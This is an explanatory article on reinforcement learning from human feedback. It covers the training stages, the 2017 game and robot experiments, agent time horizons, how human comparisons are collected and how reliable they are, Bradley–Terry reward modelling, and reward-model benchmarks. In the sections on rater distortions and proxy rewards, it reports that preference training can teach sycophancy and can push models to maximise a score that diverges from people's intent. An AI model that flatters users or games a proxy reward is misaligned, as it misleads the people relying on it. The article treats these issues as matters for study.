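# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it works, its known weaknesses, and why it struggles with long-horizon agent tasks

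## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that this model predicts people would prefer. This lets the system train on far more outputs than people could read. Developers use RLHF mainly on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, although it first drew attention in work on video games and simulated robots.

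Reinforcement learning from human feedback is useful for goals that are easy to recognise but very hard to write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Anyone can see whether the egg came out well, but ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a score, and it is not clear what that formula should include. A crude substitute, such as points for keeping the spatula moving, could easily produce a robot that moves the spatula and burns the egg. Demonstrations help when a person can do the task, but it is hard to show a robot with many joints and a non-human shape how to move, and much easier to pick the better of two attempts.

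### Policies, rewards and trajectories

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving scores. It observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. A *reward* is a number for how good an action or result was, and training changes the policy to make actions with high reward more likely. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with every observation, action and tool result in order.

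A language model fits this scheme fairly naturally. It writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. So the model is a policy, its actions are tokens, and its observations are the prompt plus the text so far. For a chatbot, the trajectory is short, consisting of a question and an answer. When the model can also run commands, open web pages and edit files, the trajectory includes those steps and their results.

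An *evaluator* is a person or model that judges an output or a trajectory. A *rater* is a person whom a developer pays to label training data, and an *AI judge* is a model used as an evaluator. A *comparison* is one judgement that output A is better than output B for the same prompt.

### The three stages

A language model fresh from pretraining, the phase in which it learns to predict the next token of huge amounts of text, may not do what a user asks. If someone requests a short note turning down a colleague's wedding invitation, the model may produce another request instead, because that is often a plausible continuation of the text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a real example. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about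 the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through RLHF and other training after pretraining, answered in two sentences and stopped.

The standard recipe gets from the first kind of model to the second in three stages.

1. **Fine-tuning on demonstrations.** The model trains on good examples of requests and answers, including some polite refusals of invitations, by the same next-token prediction as before. It now writes a note when someone asks for one.
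2. **Training a reward model.** The model writes two notes for the same request. One offers a long and slightly suspicious excuse. The other thanks the colleague, declines in a line and wishes the couple well. A rater picks the second. From many such comparisons, across many prompts, developers train a *reward model*, which gives any output a single score. It usually starts as a copy of the model from the first stage.
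3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes fresh notes, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring notes more likely. A cost for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty, restrains the changes.

The method is affordable because no person needs to read the notes in the third stage. This also creates a risk, since training maximises a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for what people want but can diverge from it.

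Lambert gives two reasons for the second and third stages, even though demonstrations already teach the model to answer. Fine-tuning on demonstrations works token by token, while reinforcement learning works on the whole response. Demonstrations also only give the model something to imitate, while reinforcement learning supplies negative examples that teach it what to avoid.

### The 2017 experiment

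Christiano's group, from OpenAI and DeepMind, began by training agents on seven Atari games and eight tasks in a physics simulator, rather than on language. In the simulator, robots had to run, reach or keep their balance. Each game and task had a known score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance.

For most tasks, the feedback came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, they marked the better clip, called it a tie, or said they could not compare the two. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

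Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in the game or simulator and trained to maximise the total reward that the reward model predicted. Software cut pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sent them to a person to compare. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, and its new scores went back to the policy. The reward model scored each moment separately, and these scores were added up for each clip. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, then converted the two totals into a probability that a person would prefer one clip to the other. The researchers trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this made performance worse than picking pairs at random.

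On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons made by a program that looked up the true score, agents did slightly better than those trained on the score itself. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the learned reward gave agents more guidance by also rewarding behaviour that usually leads up to a high score.

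Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most games, but the results varied a lot. In the racing game Enduro, raters tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the agent outperformed one trained on the real score with a standard algorithm. In Qbert, the agent never learned to finish the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

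The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, a task with no score to check against. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Another robot learned to run forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, and each human-feedback curve in the main experiments comes from a single run, so exact performance comparisons deserve some caution. There is little doubt, though, that the method needs relatively little feedback, since people gave it on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

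When the team in the paper collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had no comparisons covering the behaviour that the policy had drifted into. Collecting new comparisons during training fixed this.

RLHF began with agents acting over many steps, but the people giving feedback judged only short clips of their behaviour. Earlier researchers had asked for comparisons of whole trajectories, which Christiano estimated took about ten times more human time per data point. Short clips worked because a second or two of a robot running is usually enough to tell whether it is running well. Adding up the scores of separate moments also relies on quality being visible in short stretches, so it suits a backflip better than a piece of accounting software.

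### From game agents to chatbots, and where RLHF stands now

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers applied the method to language models. Summarisation was an early success because a rater can read two summaries of the same text and choose between them. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the method to following instructions in general and established the three-stage recipe. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year and made RLHF famous. Many companies then doubted that they needed it, and it was common in 2023 to say that fine-tuning on instructions was enough. Lambert, who worked on open models through this period, thinks the evidence clearly contradicts that view. Direct preference optimisation, a method from May 2023, made preference training simpler by training on comparisons without a separate reward model. By the end of that year, developers needed some form of preference training to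 release a good model.

In late 2026 RLHF is one part of *post-training*, which covers nearly everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Lambert's edition of 29 November 2026 divides post-training into instruction fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. RLHF is the main form of preference training. It shapes tone, format and many small preferences that are hard to quantify, and improves raw ability less.

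Most new work is now in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Lambert's team coined in 2024. RLVR now takes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made it popular, used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, and reinforcement learning's share has grown since. It is fairly clear that RLVR suits a sum, which can be checked, and RLHF suits a condolence letter, which takes judgement. The division is much less clear for an agent that spends hours on a software project, because tests can check only some of what the user wants and the rest takes judgement.

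### Long tasks and how to measure them

A *long-horizon task* takes an agent many steps that depend on each other, so the effects of early choices appear late. For example, an agent might be asked to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. It reads the logs, suspects the payment service, writes a fix and runs the tests, which pass. Forty steps later, a different error appears that makes sense only to someone who remembers what the first fix changed. If the payment service wasn't the cause, all the work since then has been based on a mistake.

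*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. The survey distinguishes horizon from how much text a model can take in at once and from whether a system retains information between sessions. A task with hundreds of steps can still fit in a short context if the surrounding software keeps summarising the work so far.

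Counting steps is awkward in practice, since one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. The best-known measure uses human time instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

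P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a human expert needs, k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's *50% time horizon*. When t equals h, the agent has an even chance.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. Not every task near the horizon has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

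Models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can finish measured by how long those tasks take a person, have grown fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to a report in The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

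The growth trend is more certain than any single time-horizon estimate. Cotra's twelve-hour estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite at the time had few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

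The kind of task is the more important limit for RLHF. METR built its original suite from well-specified tasks that a program can score, and it reports that agents do substantially worse when someone assesses their work as a whole. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where an automatic check can supply the reward, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

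Human judgement is the obvious fallback. Raters in 2017 needed only three to five seconds on average to give a judgement, but checking a week of work takes far longer, even if it can take less than a week, and a rater may still miss a mistake. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to keep supervision accurate when people cannot judge the work unaided. Most of them help the evaluator, for example with an AI system that criticises the work or a procedure that splits a large question into smaller ones.

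## Collecting human comparisons

Choosing the better of two short answers is about the easiest judgement people make in AI training, so its error rate and price are a baseline for harder work. Even for this task, developers make several decisions before the rater chooses, and each one affects what the reward model learns.

### From a prompt to a label

The prompt usually comes from a real user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that most prompts for OpenAI's InstructGPT came from people trying earlier versions of the model in a web interface, with at most 200 from any one user. The first version had no such users, so contractors made up prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's open dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, which draws on two public collections of chatbot conversations.

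The developer then needs two different outputs. They can come from two models, or from one model run twice, since a language model picks its tokens partly at random. Wang and colleagues used two models per prompt, from a pool of 17. Lambert advises using outputs from the model in training or its close relatives, because each family of models produces text with its own patterns. The data therefore becomes less useful as models change. The InstructGPT team saved time by asking raters to rank four to nine outputs at once. Nine outputs give 36 pairs, but these overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as if they were separate judgements.

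The rater usually sees the prompt, any earlier conversation and the outputs side by side. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's raters first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had just read the post might miss. Wang and colleagues let raters search the web, banned them from using language models, and asked them to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

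Raters follow written guidelines on what "better" means. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters to prefer outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and in borderline cases to choose the one they would rather get from a customer assistant. Raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic largely let raters decide for themselves what was helpful or harmful.

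Developers choose their raters in different ways too. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT using a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers. Roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers produced about 80% of Anthropic's early data, and Anthropic vetted them on their writing rather than their choices. For *HREF* (2024), a study of how to evaluate instruction following, researchers gave 50 people a qualifying test of ten easy comparisons and hired 16. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, and those who judged science or code needed a relevant degree or work experience.

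The simplest way for annotators to compare two outputs is to choose A or B. A graded preference also records how much better the chosen output is. Wang and colleagues offered six levels and an option to reject both outputs, but no tie. Developers often discard the grades later. Anthropic, for example, dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A rating instead scores a single output, for example from 1 to 5.

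### Why developers prefer comparisons to ratings

Ratings are only useful if the rater uses the scale consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Different people also use the scale differently. Comparisons avoid both problems, since a harsh rater and a generous one can still agree that response A is better than response B.

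Comparing two outputs is not always quicker than rating one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to rate a caption and were not clearly faster at comparing two, because they had to read both. The paper also cites an art-evaluation task in which a comparison took 10 seconds and a rating took 27. Comparing seems to help most when deciding takes longer than reading, so the advantage could well disappear for very long outputs.

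A comparison also doesn't measure how good either output is. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, in which case the preferred output is only less bad than the other.

Each reply in a conversation shapes what comes next, so researchers must also decide which replies raters compare. Anthropic's raters chose between two replies at every turn, and the chat continued from the one they picked, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. Wang and colleagues fixed the conversation in advance and asked only about the last reply, so three to five people could judge the same pair. Lambert raises the unsettled question of whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. That person may favour replies that flatter their own views, but having someone else judge is hardly practical in a live chat.

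### How often raters agree

With two options and no ties, random clicking would produce 50% agreement. Raters do better than that, but not hugely.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other | 72% |
| | Raters with researchers, on one subset | 77% |
| | Researchers with each other, on the same subset | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
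| | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Raters with researchers | about 63% |
| *HREF* | Each rater with the others | 60% to 74%, by type of task |

If each rater independently picks the better summary with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72% then implies that each rater is right about 83% of the time, so about 17% of labels are wrong rather than 28%. On the same assumptions, the majority of three raters should match an equally accurate researcher about 78% of the time. The OpenAI team measured 77%, up from 72% for a single rater. So disagreement about summaries looks a lot like independent error, which extra labels can average out. The team still usually bought one label per comparison, because it preferred to have more comparisons.

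Some of the disagreement comes from people changing their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much" better (73.9%) than when they had called it "slightly" better (58.6%).

Filtering can make the raters behind a published dataset appear to agree more than they did. Wang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. But they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair and removing pairs where those three still disagreed strongly. In its predecessor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after similar filtering and extra checks. *Diverging Preferences*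 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas for unfiltered preference labels of 0.389 in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in another dataset, MultiPref. Filtering does not always improve the reward model. In the summarisation project, excluding the raters who agreed least with others did not help, and including low-confidence labels worked better than omitting them.

### What a label costs

For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items from each dataset, taking just under a minute per judgement. Explaining their reasoning afterwards took about five times as long. At the $16 an hour that the *HREF* researchers paid, a one-minute judgement costs about 27 cents, excluding the vendor's margin and any second opinion.

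Published estimates are higher. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled sample at $1.30 to $1.55, against one or two cents for a sample that AI models write and label. The human figure is the total crowdworker bill of a 2022 project divided by its number of samples, so it is only a rough guide to current prices and covers only the raters' labour. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a pair labelled by three people cost 6.3 yuan, a little under a dollar.

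Large projects also spend money on organising the work. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. It might deliver data weekly for six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones, while the two sides work out what the instructions mean. By his account, developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model.

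### Distortions in the labels

Averaging removes random mistakes but not shared ones. The best-known shared bias is towards long answers and heavy formatting, and Lambert considers both easier to detect and correct than most. The evidence on length is mixed. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no preference for longer answers in its human labels, and suggested that differences in set-up might explain why other studies had. Raters also disagree with each other over length and formatting. When Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements by hand, length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32% respectively.

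The evidence that a confident tone biases raters is stronger, because researchers varied the tone deliberately. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters preferred more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also skewed how they marked errors. They gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences. Anthropic saw something similar in 2022, when raters who had been told that lying isn't helpful still often preferred answers with broken web links, although clicking the links would have shown they were broken.

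People also reward agreement with their own views, which is the root of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*).

Fatigue is harder to establish. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. For two of the three, runs of five or more became more common in the same late batches where agreement fell most steeply. They seem to have been labelling with less attention, but the sample is tiny and the task did not involve comparing outputs.

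Inconsistent raters' scores may also be skewed in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied people who rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since someone who gives nearly everything 100 will look very consistent. The team also accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

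In a paper dated 30 September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a framework for auditing whether a rater's passing state, such as strain from hours of distressing material, changes what the rater rewards. If a fraction f of labels come from raters whose state changes their probability of preferring response A by δ, the overall preference for A moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

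They predict that strained raters favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. To check whether models have learned this preference, an auditor would give them 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and strongly the answers validate the user. The effect should be strong on the distressing prompts and weak on the neutral ones.

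Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the framework on real data. Their pilot, on three versions of the open model Tülu 3 8B, is still a plan, and the values of f and δ are only illustrative. A positive result would show only that the pattern exists in models' answers. Tracing it to raters would take controlled experiments or records of individual raters over time, which companies rarely release. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, so for now the idea is only plausible.

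### When raters want different things

Raters can disagree even without these distortions, because often neither answer is better. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and traced most of them to taste or unclear prompts rather than mistakes. In one example, raters disagree about how technical an explanation of "Schrödinger's cat" should be for a user who has overheard the term.

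Suppose half the raters are new to physics and 90% of them prefer a plain answer, while the other half are physics graduates and 90% of them prefer a technical one. The Bradley–Terry model sets the gap between the two answers' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred. With only the newcomers' labels, the plain answer would lead by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and with only the graduates' labels it would trail by the same amount. When the labels are pooled, each answer wins half the time and the gap is zero, so the reward model rates the answers as equally good even though almost none of the raters think so. If newcomers make up 60% of the raters, the plain answer wins 58% of the time and leads by about 0.3. Training can amplify this slight preference, which neither group holds, until the model gives everyone plain answers.

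In practice, reward models often don't score two responses equally when raters are split between them. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models picked a winner on these pairs about as decisively as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority vote.

One way to address this is to record who gave each label. The reward model in the example fails because it has no information about the reader, and more pooled data would not supply it. Developers can also use these records to see whose preferences they are collecting. When OpenAI surveyed its summarisation raters, 21 replied, of whom 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

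Developers can then model the groups separately. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites several such methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group the model currently serves worst. Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer, which made the models better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Neither approach settles what the model should write when it doesn't know who is asking. *Hidden Consensus* also warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still select one target and discard other acceptable answers.

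Written principles help when raters disagree because they understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. A principle could also tell the model to ask about the user's background, such as how much physics they know. But when people want incompatible things, a principle replaces the judgement of the majority of raters with its author's.

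## Turning comparisons into a reward function

The reward model has to score anything the policy might write, including outputs no rater has seen. It is trained on the assumption that every output has a hidden score and that raters usually pick the output with the higher one.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, makes this assumption exact. If outputs A and B for the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

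P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%.

Nobody can observe the scores themselves. Developers have only the raters' choices, so they look for the scores that would have made those choices most probable. For one comparison, the loss is

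loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss across the dataset.

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2.0 to a polite note turning down a wedding invitation and 0.8 to one with a long excuse. The gap is 1.2, so the model's predicted probability that the rater will choose the polite note is about 0.77. If the rater chooses it, the loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26. If the rater chooses the excuse, which had a predicted probability of about 0.23, the loss is about 1.46.

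The two choices also push the scores in opposite directions. The size of each push equals the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater rejected, so the expected choice widens the gap with a push of 0.23 and the surprising one narrows it with a push of 0.77. If raters pick the polite note 77% of the time, the pushes cancel out on average and the gap stays at 1.2.

Most pairs have only one label, though, and the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Opposite labels on similar pairs help keep the model from becoming overconfident, and so does short training. Lambert says the usual practice is to go through the data once. This may be too cautious. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained many reward models under controlled conditions, and eight of the best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

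### What comparisons cannot settle

The loss depends only on the differences between scores. If the two notes scored 12.0 and 10.8 instead, the gap, the probability and the loss would be the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training on them. Since raters compare outputs for the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores wouldn't change the loss either. So a wedding note with a score of 3 is not necessarily better than a tax answer with a score of 1, and a score of zero doesn't mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

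The size of the gap is also ambiguous, because the formula treats rater noise as closeness in quality. If one note is far better but raters misread the pair 17% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.83/0.17), or about 1.6. Two notes of similar quality, on which careful raters split 83 to 17 as a matter of taste, would get the same gap. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the 83% estimate more precise.

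Christiano's team allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% and limits the effect of a misclick. If the reward model scores one output 8 points above the other and the rater picks the lower-scoring one, the loss is about 3 instead of 8.

A plain choice also doesn't record how much the difference matters to the person choosing. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by a Borda count when the labels leave out something that affected the choice, such as who made it. A Borda count reflects how often each output beats the alternatives rather than how much people benefit on average. If six users in ten slightly prefer a recipe without an allergy warning and the other four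 badly need the warning, the recipe without it gets the higher score.

Meta tried to recover some of this information for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the loss, so an output that raters strongly preferred had to lead by more. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale. *Diffusion Reward Models* instead predicts a spread of scores, as do the models of Zhang and colleagues. A small network turns random noise into one plausible score, and repeating this many times shows the spread. The spread is more likely to have several peaks when people disagree. Reinforcement learning still needs one number per output, so developers must reduce the spread to an average or a cautious lower estimate.

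### Adding up the steps of a trajectory

For clips of an agent's behaviour, the summed rewards of each clip take the place of the two scores:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(Σ r(o_t, a_t) in clip 1 − Σ r(o_t, a_t) in clip 2)

Here r(o_t, a_t) is the predicted reward for taking action a_t after observation o_t. If the steps score 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 in one clip and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 in the other, the totals are 2.0 and 0.8, and the probability is again 0.77. Because the rater judges only the whole clip, the reward model has to learn from many overlapping examples which moments made the difference. These judgments are a much weaker guide than labels on individual steps.

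Adding up the rewards in a clip assumes that people don't care when something happens within it, as Christiano's group acknowledged. It also assumes that they ignore what came before the clip and what is about to follow. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any points, so the sum favours the first, but most people would presumably prefer the second. A sum can also favour a bad decision that happened to turn out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket.

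Knox's team proposed that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that an ideal policy could still collect from that point. The car heading for the wall has high regret because its prospects have collapsed.

To test this, the researchers taught people the rules and payoffs of a delivery game, then asked them to compare short clips of a van moving around a map. On 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the average loss was 0.62 for the sum, 0.57 for regret, and 0.69 for guessing. Regret fits better than the sum, but neither model predicts individual choices very well. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which becomes less plausible as the task gets harder. *Influencing Humans to Conform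 to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes the sum's continued appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research built on it.

The choice between the two models hardly matters for chatbots. Two complete answers to the same prompt start from the same point and have nothing after them, so both models make the same predictions. Their predictions differ for excerpts from a long agent trajectory. Ten steps of reading logs can look less productive than ten steps of editing the payment service, even when the logs would have shown that the payment service was fine.

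Tasks of variable length create a further problem. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there as quickly as possible. If every step is given two extra points, the agent gains a point per step and its best policy is never to reach the goal. Yet both reward functions predict the same preferences between clips of equal length, because the extra points cancel. Researchers have often avoided this problem by making every attempt the same length, but that doesn't work for an agent that must decide when a job is done.

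### Scalar and generative reward models

To build the standard reward model for text, developers replace a language model's next-token prediction layer with a small linear layer that outputs a single number. This layer computes the number from the model's internal state at the final token, when the model has processed the prompt and the whole output. During training, the model scores the chosen and rejected outputs separately, and the loss compares the two scores. After training, it can score any output in one pass.

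A *generative reward model* instead writes its judgement as text. In the most common set-up, a language model receives a prompt, two outputs and instructions on what to look for, then writes a short assessment and picks the better output. Developers can use an ordinary chat model or train one specially for judging. A person can read the reasons, but each token of reasoning takes more compute, as *CAMEL* (2026) points out. Scalar models use less compute but give no explanation.

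It is unclear whether scalar or generative reward models are more accurate. Lambert finds that generative models tend to trail on reward-model benchmarks, while *RRC* (2026) reports that they rank outputs much more accurately when both types train on the same preferences. Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little up to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

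A model that ranks outputs better does not necessarily provide a better reward. *RRC* found that the advantage of generative models almost disappeared when their judgements served as scores in reinforcement learning. A common method uses the probability that the model assigns to its verdict as the score. After the model has reasoned to a verdict, this probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it no longer distinguishes a slightly better output from a much better one.

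### Accuracy on current benchmarks

A benchmark for reward models usually pairs a prompt with one good output and one or more worse ones, then counts how often the model scores the good one highest. Raw human preferences are too unreliable to determine which output is good. If raters are right 83% of the time, as the agreement figures for summaries imply, even a perfect reward model would match only 83% of their labels. Many benchmarks therefore rely on outputs with verifiable errors.

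RewardBench, from 2024, is the most widely used benchmark for reward models, and the better models now score well above 90% on it. Malik and colleagues built a harder successor, RewardBench 2, mostly from unpublished prompts by real users. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one correct output from four, so guessing scores about 25%. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. Each question has four answers in different styles, and each answer has a prompt written to suit it. For example, one prompt about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

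The table follows a single scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, across five benchmarks. The first three figures come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

| Benchmark | What it emphasises | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 50% | 93.7% |
| RM-Bench | Subtle errors, misleading style | 50% | 82.6% |
| JudgeBench | Objective judgement on complex tasks | 50% | 73.4% |
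| RewardBench 2 | One correct output among four | about 25% | 78.4% |
| RMGAP | Fit to the style requested, in pairs | 50% | 70.0% |

Other models do better on some of these tests. A related Skywork model scores 96.0% on RM-Bench, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and another has the top RewardBench 2 score, 84.1%. The second model scores 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A learned score is poorly suited to checking that instruction, since a few lines of code could do it perfectly.

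The best of 24 reward models scored 70.0% on RMGAP, and none picked the most suitable of the four answers even half the time. Developers who want a model to adapt to its users should probably worry more about these results than about gaining another point on RewardBench.

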